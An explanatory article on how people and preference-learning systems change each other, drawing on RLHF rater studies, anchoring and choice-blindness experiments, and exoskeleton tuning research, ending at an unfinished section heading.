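# How people and preference-learning systems change each other

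## What happens when a system learns from people who are learning from it

A preference-learning system is a computer program that adjusts its behaviour to what people seem to want, using their ratings, choices or bodily responses as evidence. Chatbots, video feeds and motorised leg braces can all work this way. People also change as they use the system. They get practice with it, encounter things they otherwise would not have, and become used to a certain standard. These changes affect their later responses, which the system then learns from.

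*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired online workers to chat with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In the last phase, the company retrained the chatbot on the workers' choices roughly once a week for about five weeks, and the workers judged each new version. That phase yielded 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier versions. At one stage, about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. A rater who stayed to the end therefore judged a series of chatbots, the later ones trained partly on that rater's own choices. The instructions left the meaning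 of "helpful" largely to the raters' intuition, so neither the raters nor the chatbot had a fixed standard for it.

### From comparisons to a new chatbot

Preference elicitation means getting information about what a person wants through questions, comparisons, ratings or observed choices. Developers of language models mostly use comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody can write down a formula for "good".

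The modern procedure for training on these comparisons predates modern chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, and the program learned from their choices. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the reward comes from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to correct harmful or unwanted behavior that language models learn from their training text.

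In each round of training, the current chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks one. After many picks, the developers train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, to give higher scores to the replies raters tended to pick. The chatbot then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's policy (its rule for choosing what to write) towards replies that scored well. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the starting version. The updated chatbot then writes the next pairs of replies for the raters.

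The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Fitting works in reverse, calculating the scores from the raters' choices. If raters picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted scores are about 1 apart; if they picked A in only 60, the scores are about 0.41 apart. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict the chance that one beats the other.

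Two features of the formula matter once raters can change. First, it depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. If a rater becomes equally stricter about all replies, their comparisons stay the same, though their star ratings would fall. Second, inconsistent answers have the same effect as weaker preferences. Suppose that, for the earlier pair with a gap of 1, a tired rater answers at random 57% of the time and judges as before the rest of the time. A's share drops from 73% to 60%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.41, just as it would if A had become less appealing. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers, but they assumed that the share of random answers stayed constant at 10%.

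Developers go back to the raters because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those the raters have compared, and every update makes the chatbot's replies less like those. For this reason, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) project collected comparisons in weekly batches, always with the latest version of the chatbot. Bai and colleagues tested whether this helps by training two chatbots on about 44,000 comparisons each, one with comparisons from the earliest model only and the other with an even mix of early and late ones. Raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mix. Developers therefore have a good engineering reason to keep collecting comparisons, and vendors sell this as a routine service. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers comparisons weekly for about six weeks. Developers now use AI models as raters too, but how they divide the work between human and machine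 judgement for the newest chatbots is not public.

### The same loop with other signals

Engineers of wearable robots use a similar loop called human-in-the-loop optimization. People's responses to these devices are often too hard to predict accurately (Slade, Atkeson and colleagues, 2024), so engineers search for good settings by trial. An exoskeleton (a motorised brace that adds force at a joint such as the hip or ankle) runs one setting for a while, sensors record how the wearer responds, and an algorithm picks the next setting. The usual signal is the metabolic energy the wearer uses to walk, but the wearer's preference can be used instead. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control and let them adjust a hip exoskeleton until it felt right. The wearer is also learning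 to walk in the device during tuning, so a setting that feels awkward in the first minutes may feel fine an hour later.

A recommender system picks films, songs or posts for users and infers their preferences from clicks, ratings or purchases, often without asking them anything. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a cycle in which the system makes recommendations, observes the feedback, retrains on all the data so far and recommends again. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how recommendations also change people's interests and habits, and how the changed behaviour becomes training data for the next round.

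Some commercial chatbots combine the two kinds of signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to trained raters' comparisons. The developers also fitted models to what ordinary users did, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, and used those models to select training examples. The stated goal was engagement, so a user who came to enjoy the characters more would have counted as a success, whatever the reason.

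### Two updates, one of them missing

A little notation makes the common structure visible. Let xₜ be what the learner shows or does at step t, and uₜ the person's answer, which may be a pick, a click or a change in breathing. Let Dₜ stand for the learner's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what it shows next. Let zₜ be the state of the person: tastes, beliefs, skills, mood, habits of answering. Then

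uₜ = g(zₜ, xₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Dₜ₊₁ = h(Dₜ, xₜ, uₜ)

The top line is the answer, which depends on the person and the item. The middle line is the person's update, and the bottom line is the learner's. Dₜ appears in the person's update because the wearer of a device feels its settings directly; a chatbot or a recommender affects the person only through the items xₜ. News, sleep and other people also change z, and a fuller version would give them their own term. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes the same form for the human half of a system in which people steer a cursor with their muscles. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar form, in which the person's "cognitive state" covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome.

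The standard pipeline models only the learner's update. It treats z as a constant, so the reward model estimates how one unchanging judge would score any reply. Bai and colleagues, for example, combined each week's comparisons with all the earlier ones and fitted a single set of scores to them, which makes sense if picks from the first and fifth weeks express the same judgement. Recommenders make the same assumption. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) points to matrix factorization, a classic method that fills in a table of every user's rating of every item and assumes the true ratings never change.

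Leaving out the person's update is sometimes harmless. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which recommendations pull users' tastes towards what is recommended. Under certain conditions, a recommender in this model still learns the population's preferences, even though it wrongly assumes that users don't change. Regular retraining also lets the learner follow a moving z, with a lag. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a method that would shorten the lag by inferring the reward from a few example comparisons, without retraining each time preferences shift. But a learner that follows a change closely may still have no estimate of how much of the change it caused.

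### Four things a changed answer can mean

The learner records uₜ but never observes z. The recorded value is called a stated preference here, whether the person typed a rating or clicked. Economists usually reserve "stated" for replies to questions and call observed choices "revealed" preferences, and *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) applies their usage to robots. The underlying preference is the stable disposition, if any, that the answer expresses. When answers in the fifth week differ from those in the first, there are at least four possible explanations.

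1. The items changed. The chatbot has improved, so a rater who used to choose between a good reply and a bad one now chooses between two good ones and splits almost evenly.
2. The person gained skill or information. A rater who has checked a few links now spots an invented web address that would have earned a reply credit in the first week.
3. The person answers differently, with a new scale, criterion or strategy. A rater who has grown used to better chatbots gives three stars to a reply that once got four, though it is as welcome as ever.
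4. The underlying preference changed. After months of terse replies a user has come to like terse writing and now looks for it in books and newspapers as well.

In the notation, a change of items changes x but not z, while the other three kinds of change are changes in z. Showing the same person the same pair of replies again rules out only a change of items. In pooled data, the answers may also shift because different people are answering, even if no individual has changed.

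As people get better at using a system, their responses to it can change greatly while their goal stays the same. In *LIMIT*, Christie and Losey (2024) built an interface that guides people with lights, sounds or vibrations that have no agreed meanings at the start. In one task, the user looks for a lost phone. The interface learns which light patterns send this user in which direction, while the user learns to read the patterns. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. The user can respond to the same pattern differently on the tenth trial than on the first, even though the goal is still to find the phone.

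Other cases are hard to classify. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to forget that and help her order a burger. She might make the same request because she has had good news from a doctor, because she has lost interest in healthy eating, or because she wants both to eat healthily and to have the burger, and voices whichever desire is stronger at the moment.

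What a developer should do depends on why the ratings changed. If the items changed, the old comparisons are still valid. If the raters learned to catch invented links, their newer answers deserve more weight. If only their use of the scale changed, the developer can correct for it. If the underlying preference changed, there is no error to correct, and the developer has to decide whether to serve the earlier preference or the later one. Common practice draws fewer distinctions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the sources of error in preference data and prescribes calibration tasks and periodic audits. Calibration brings raters back to a reference standard, which is appropriate when their use of the scale has drifted but works poorly when they have learned something the standard lacks.

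In practice, it is hard to tell whether a change in the data comes from the replies or from the people rating them. Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for pairs from the earliest chatbot, 70% for pairs from an intermediate stage and 67% for pairs from the weekly retrained versions. They attributed the decline to the replies, since two good replies are hard to tell apart. In a separate check, accuracy also fell when they looked only at pairs in which both replies scored high, which fits that explanation. But the workforce had also changed during the project, and the raters had probably improved. When an older chatbot later won by a different margin than before, the researchers listed "changes in crowdworker expectations" among the possible reasons.

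At Meta the drop was steeper. A reward model with data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of raters' picks in September's batch and 57.2% in October's, where chance is 50%. For live conversations the figures were 60.8% and 50.3%. Nie and colleagues had kept the raters' guidelines nearly constant, and once they added the October data, a single model reached 72.1% on October's batch and 71.5% on September's. That counts against the idea that raters had reversed their verdicts on the same kind of reply, because one set of scores could not then have fitted both months. The raters' standards could still have changed, because one model can learn a separate standard for each month if the conversations look different enough.

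## How being asked for a preference changes the answer

Asking people what they prefer can change their answers even before the system has learned anything from them. A rater asked to score a chatbot's reply out of 100 may never have had an opinion about such replies and so has to make one up, and that first score can influence later ones. To measure how much the system has changed its raters, researchers need to know how much the questions alone would have changed them.

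### Constructed or discovered

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. They typically chose the bet with a good chance of a small win, but put a higher price on the bet with a small chance of a large win. If both answers came from a single stored preference, the two would match. Slovic argued that people often have no such preference ready and construct an answer from whatever the question makes prominent. A question about price, for instance, draws attention to the size of the prize.

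The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival account in the 1990s, the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have stable preferences but know them poorly in unfamiliar situations, so their early choices are erratic. With practice, feedback and real stakes, they learn what they want and their choices become more consistent.

People may come to answer consistently because they have discovered what they want, or because they remember their first answer and keep later ones in line with it. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test is to give groups of people different arbitrary starting points and then let them practise. If they are discovering stable preferences, the groups' answers should converge.

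### Arbitrary starting points

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran several tests of this kind in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In the first, they showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a box of Belgian chocolates. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay, with a real chance of having to buy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The social security digits acted as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later estimates towards it. The anchor changed how much students would pay, but more than 95% of them still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

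Students might not know what keyboards cost, so the next experiment used something with no market price. In it, 132 participants listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents. After that, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for further bursts of 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more to hear longer bursts. Over nine rounds with real money and real noise, the two groups' prices showed no sign of converging.

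An auction did not remove the anchor's effect either. People in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the right to be paid for listening. Those whose anchor was 10 cents bid 67 cents on average for a minute of noise, and those whose anchor was a dollar bid $2.11. Bids within each group converged, but around that group's own arbitrary level. In another experiment, everyone heard three different sounds, paired with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the last sound, people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, although the latest anchor should have had the opposite effect.

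This is evidence against the discovery account, though a defender could reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice. The size of the anchor's effect is also uncertain, because it was weaker when Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014.

In a version of the experiment with longer noises, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security numbers as anchors. Those with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers $3.55. The students then ranked the noise among everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and those with high numbers ranked it no worse than the others did. The anchor had changed the price they put on the noise, but apparently not how much they disliked it.

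Even with that distinction, people do not always have a stable underlying preference. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three economists, presents studies in which some people had no pre-existing sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. But the distinction does suggest that comparisons are safer than scores out of 100, because an anchor that shifts every score equally does not affect how they compare. Recommenders that display a predicted rating beside each film give users an anchor every time they look.

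### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

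Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating chatbot replies. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs and wrote justifications for ten of their picks. For four of those ten, the page showed the reply the worker had rejected and labeled it the worker's choice. The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker was then shown a garbled alternative that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

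Some workers may have missed the swap because they remembered dull text poorly. The justification page didn't show the other reply, so they had nothing to compare with, and some who raised no objection still gave justifications that fitted their original pick. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something had been wrong. Workers' picks also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so either the pairs were close calls or the workers were careless. The experiment shows that raters hold such judgements loosely. It doesn't show that the clicks recorded in ordinary training are wrong, because an ordinary pipeline records the first click and never swaps it.

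Loosely held judgements still matter if many could have gone either way. Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer tracking accuracy would hardly notice. The average gap between the scores of better and worse replies was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the small model, and about 33% for a larger one.

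Johansson et al. (2013) tested whether swaps affect later choices, which Wu did not. Participants chose between pairs of faces, chose again between the same pairs, and then rated the attractiveness of each face separately. They again noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In the second round, a swap made them more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they later rated that face as more attractive. Wu also cites work in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

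### When choosing seems to change liking

No deception may be needed. Since 1956 psychologists have studied whether an honest choice changes preferences, mostly with a procedure called the free-choice paradigm:

1. Participants rate or rank a set of items, such as posters.
2. They choose between two items that they placed close together.
3. They rate or rank the whole set again.

After choosing between two items, people tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the spread. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something with good points, which people relieve by deciding that the rejected item was not so good.

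Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the procedure can produce a spread when nobody's preference has changed. Suppose 100 people each give posters A and B 6 points out of 10. Half of them really value A at 7 and B at 5, the other half the reverse, and the tied ratings are just noise. When they choose, each person picks the poster they really prefer 80% of the time. The 50 people who choose A are then 40 who prefer A and 10 who prefer B. In the second rating, if the noise averages out, this group gives A

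(40 × 7 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 6.6

and by the same sum gives B 5.4. A has gained 0.6 points and B has lost 0.6, a spread of 1.2. The people who chose B produce the same spread in the other direction. The choice has merely sorted people by tastes they already had.

Chen and Risen's general proof follows the same reasoning. Write d for A's lead over B in the first rating. Assume that preferences guide both ratings and choices, and that ratings are noisy. People who choose A will then, on average, like A better relative to B than people who choose B do, and their second ratings will reflect it. If A's average lead across everyone is still d, it follows that

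average second lead among those who chose A > d > average second lead among those who chose B

A's choosers have moved towards A and B's choosers towards B, so the spread is positive in both groups. The average lead may not stay at d, because an item that came out ahead partly by luck tends to lose some of its lead next time. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. In the poster example the items start level, so there is no lead to lose and the artefact appears in full.

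The remedy is to let some participants choose only after the second ranking. Their choice reflects their existing tastes just as well, but it cannot have caused any change between the two rankings. Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it.

| Experiment | Spread, choice before second ranking | Spread, choice after second ranking | Difference |
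|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who would receive one of 12 chosen prints | 2.20 places | 1.75 places | 0.45 |
| 100 students, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 places | 0.94 places | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, the difference was well within what chance could produce. In the second, it was borderline (p = 0.06), and about half of the apparent effect was present before anyone had made a choice.

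The same error can occur without any ratings. Chen and Risen discuss a study in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. They chose the rejected one only 37% of the time, which the researchers compared with 50%. But if A is the sticker chosen first, B the rejected one and C the third, three of the six possible orders of preference put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B. Children who had fixed tastes and chose by them would therefore pick B about a third of the time.

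Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the old design. Others switched to designs that remove the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled those studies in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and their meta-analysis supports the conclusion in the title. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also note that spread appears when people choose without knowing which item they are picking, so their taste cannot have guided the choice. The choice-blindness results with faces also suggest that choosing changes preferences, since existing taste would have favoured the faces people really picked. The effect therefore seems to be real, but smaller than the raw spread.

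Analysts can make the same mistake with data from recommenders. If users' earlier ratings were noisy and an analyst groups users by what they clicked, each group's later ratings would move somewhat towards its clicks even if clicking didn't change anyone's tastes. The analyst might mistake all of this movement for an effect of clicking.

### How steady real ratings are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before trying to combine them better. They distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones, from measurement artefacts such as careless reading, and from non-attitudes, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. To tell these apart, they suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options,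 and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "kind" every time would pass all these checks. A rater whose criteria shifted while they read earlier outputs might also pass, if the answers being compared all came after the shift.

The researchers looked for such repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same message at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same routine answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions cannot be applied to ratings in general, because the search picked out only inconsistent cases. The classification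 also depended on the researchers' sense of what people could plausibly care about. And PRISM raters could see several replies to an opening message side by side, so a greeting might score lower next to a better one.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is more controlled. In it, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, but this is a direct sign that wording affects the score.

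The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests and shifts the average rating by 13 points. To get there, the researchers gave each rater an inconsistency score for each theme, such as self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random requests scored by the same rater

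A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. According to the paper's appendix, filtering would shift the average by less than this gap. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% needs a similar correction, because removing inconsistent raters reversed closer to 11% of verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn only from consistent raters reversed the verdict of mixed panels on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels drawn only from inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure appears to combine the effect of removing inconsistent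 raters with the effect of removing consistent ones.

The measure may also count careful raters as inconsistent, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from innocent to plainly harmful, and two requests about self-harm can deserve very different scores. A rater who gives every request on the subject a 90 counts as consistent. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between strict raters and discriminating ones. The dataset also had a target of 64% of requests in the middle three of eleven harm levels, and verdicts on such borderline requests flip easily. The repeated and reworded items are better evidence of unstable answers than the filtering result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

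### Training raters to fit the model

If how a question is asked affects the answer, developers can use that effect on purpose. Developers usually look for a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose in the way a given formula describes.

The participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving across a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. A rater who adds up the points within each clip (the partial return) prefers the first vehicle, while a rater who considers how far each vehicle fell short of the best possible play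 (its regret) prefers the second. Both raters want the vehicle to score well, but a learner that assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried three ways of steering the answers, each against a control group.

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, with 42 controls. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but answers moved clearly towards whichever rule was on display.
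- **Teaching the rule.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one quantity or the other, with practice and feedback. Both groups moved clearly towards their rule. In a follow-up, new groups learned a rule in this game and then judged clips from another game with different scoring. Partial return carried over and regret did not, perhaps because calculating it tired people out.
- **Changing the question.** Groups of nine saw different wordings. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers modestly towards partial return, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" A question about better decision-making had no reliable effect. In a follow-up with random events in the game, a third wording moved people significantly towards regret, which was not the rule it was meant to encourage.

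In most conditions the learner then recovered the scoring rules better than it did from the control group's answers. The main exception was the group that learned partial return and judged clips from the same game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This is easy to believe when the method is to change the question. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision. A person can hold both views at once, and which one they express depends on whether the question is about outcomes or decisions.

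It is harder to tell whether teaching people a rule changes their own preferences. The experimenters set the participants' goal because they needed a known scoring system to check the results. No one measured the participants' own tastes before and after, so the experiment could not have detected a change in them. The follow-up does show that people can carry a way of answering from one task to another. These studies cannot rule out that practising a way of answering for weeks on questions about politics or medicine would also affect what people choose for themselves.

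Testing the claim would require a second measure that the training did not target. The earlier experiments included such measures, with opposite results. The social security numbers changed the price people put on hearing a noise but not how they ranked it among other annoyances, whereas false feedback about faces changed both later choices and the separate ratings at the end. A developer who trains raters to answer by a rule cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

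## How people change while a device is being tuned to them

Exoskeleton researchers can ask wearers how a setting feels and measure its effects on their bodies. Having both kinds of evidence makes it easier to tell a gain in skill from a change in taste. New wearers also change a good deal within a few hours, so even small studies can detect the change.

### Practice during tuning

An algorithm that tunes an exoskeleton for low effort needs an estimate of the wearer's energy use at each setting. Sensors provide this from the wearer's breathing, which responds slowly, so each setting takes minutes to test. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, used a pair of ankle exoskeletons whose assistance depended on four numbers: the strength of the peak torque (the twisting force at the joint), when in the stride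 the peak came, and how long the torque took to rise and to fall. Their algorithm tested a batch of assistance patterns for two minutes each and ranked them by the wearer's energy use. It then moved its estimate of the best pattern towards those that required less energy and drew the next batch around the new estimate. Each batch took about 18 minutes.

This ranking is reliable only if the wearer stays much the same from one pattern to the next. To see how much wearers change, Poggensee and Collins recruited 15 people who had never used such a device and trained them over five days, starting each day with 72 minutes of walking. One group walked with a single generic pattern, the average of the patterns that tuning had produced for ten people in a pilot study. For the second group, the algorithm kept tuning the pattern, resuming each day where it had stopped. For the third, the algorithm restarted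 every day, so these wearers kept encountering very different patterns.

Every participant also returned to the generic pattern at intervals, so the researchers could measure how energy use changed while the setting stayed the same. On the first day, the generic pattern cut energy use by an average of 10% compared with wearing the device while its motors gave no help.

| Training | Saving with the generic pattern after training | Practice needed |
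|---|---|---|
| Generic pattern only | 28% | 218 minutes |
| Tuning continued from day to day | 31% | 131 minutes |
| Tuning restarted every day | 18% | 81 minutes |

"Practice needed" is the time until a curve fitted to the group's energy use came within 5% of its final level. It was 109 minutes for all 15 people together. The wearers in the last row needed only 81 minutes, but they levelled off early at a smaller saving, so their shorter time does not mean that restarting is a fast way to learn. Poggensee and Collins suspect that these wearers settled on a cautious way of walking that worked tolerably with every pattern.

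With continued tuning, the wearers' own customized patterns saved 39.6%. About 10 points of that saving were available before training, practice added about 21, and customization added the last 9. These figures underlie the paper's summary that training supplied about half of the benefit and customization about a quarter. The split is approximate because the 10% is an average over all 15 people, while the later figures come from one group. The customized patterns also had a higher peak torque than the generic one, so some of the 9 points may come from stronger assistance rather than a better personal fit.

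These results support one of the four explanations for a changed answer, a gain in skill. The generic pattern was the same every time, and energy use is measured, so it doesn't depend on how generously a person rates the device. The wearers had learned to walk with the device. As they improved, they took less mechanical power from the same torque pattern, so they were not improving by letting the motors do more of the work.

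The best setting also changed. The algorithm settled on the timing of peak torque within about two batches, but the amount of peak torque it chose was still rising after 20. By extrapolation, the researchers estimated that the torque would level off after about 32 hours of tuning, at about 50% above its value when the experiment ended, though with very wide uncertainty. A torque that an algorithm picks on the first day may therefore suit a novice but be too weak for the same person a week later.

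Many wearers said at first that they disliked the assistance and found the generic pattern too strong, but by the end they said they were more comfortable with it. Poggensee and Collins did not measure these preferences directly. The remarks could reflect a gain in skill, but the wearers could also have just got used to the sensation or come to like being pushed.

People sometimes adapt faster than this. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, people wearing a powered hip exoskeleton adapted in under five minutes and changed little for the rest of a 30-minute walk. This may be because hips are easier to assist than ankles. A short trial can also miss slow learning, because a curve fitted to too little data tends to level off too soon.

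### Letting the wearer choose

Researchers can also let the wearer guide the tuning. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) describes an algorithm that tunes four settings from the wearer's stated preferences, much as developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its responses. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people tune ankle exoskeletons themselves as they walked. Twelve participants were new to the devices and twelve were knowledgeable about them. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, they touched points on a blank grid on a tablet, where one axis changed the strength of the torque and the other changed its timing. Nobody told them what the axes did, so they had to choose settings by feel.

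Participants took 105 seconds on average to find a setting they liked. When they repeated the search, their chosen torques typically varied by only 1.7 newton-metres, while preferences across the whole study ranged from 7.9 to 19.4. Their choices were much more consistent than the scores of the rater who gave the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Height and weight, which engineers commonly use to tune such devices, did not predict what people chose, so the choices provided information that an expert would have missed.

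Even so, the new users preferred higher torque as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable users preferred higher torque than the new ones. The most likely explanation for the rise is a gain in skill, because the torque that saved the most energy also rose with practice in the experiment by Poggensee and Collins. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* likewise reports that experienced wearers can walk comfortably with larger torques than new wearers can. The new users may instead have changed their criterion, looking first for a setting that felt safe and later for one that helped. The rise cannot be explained by a change in the options, because the grid stayed the same throughout, or by a stricter or more generous rating scale, because the participants picked settings and did not score them.

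Ingraham and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not record energy use alongside the choices, so a change in underlying preference remains possible. The comparison between new and knowledgeable users is weaker evidence than the rise within the new group, because people who enjoy strong assistance may be more likely to take an interest in exoskeletons. In that case, the two groups would have differed before any exposure to the devices.

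People's ratings of a device can rise even when nobody is tuning it. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026) strapped ten people into a stiff exoskeleton that moved their legs along three walking patterns for two minutes each, in varying order. One pattern was a prediction of how that person walks, one was an average and one was a stranger's. The participants' overall ratings of comfort and naturalness did not differ reliably between the patterns, but on a seven-point scale they rated the third trial 1.43 points more comfortable and 1.35 points more natural than the first, whichever pattern came third. At the end they ranked the patterns and were confident in their rankings, although the rankings for comfort and naturalness followed the order of the trials rather than the patterns.

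This drift comes from exposure alone, and an algorithm that tries settings in sequence could easily count it as progress. Either a gain in skill or a change in how people used the scale would explain it. The forces at the knee did not change reliably from trial to trial, which slightly favours the second explanation, but data from ten people and one joint are not enough to decide.

Schäfer and colleagues measured energy use, which the study with the blank grid did not. Their 11 participants, all new to exoskeletons, adjusted four timings of a hip device while the peak torque stayed fixed. Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average, and participants tried each setting for about 19 seconds. The settings they chose varied widely from person to person and reduced energy use by 16.6% compared with the inactive device.

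The researchers then shifted each timing away from the wearer's choice, one at a time, by up to 8% of a stride. None of the four timings significantly affected the energy saving. Energy use was roughly flat around the preferred setting, so people probably stopped there for another reason, such as comfort. The starting point may also have influenced their choices, as it did in the anchoring experiments, because everyone began from the same timings. Schäfer and colleagues recommend randomising the starting timings in future.

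Each person tuned the device only once, so the study contains no changed answers and cannot support any of the four explanations. But its flat energy curve shows a problem that later studies could face. Suppose a wearer retunes the device next month and picks a timing 5% of a stride later. If the wearer uses the same energy at both timings, measuring energy will not reveal whether they have gained skill, changed criterion or happened to stop at a different point on the flat part of the curve.

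### A model of the adapting wearer

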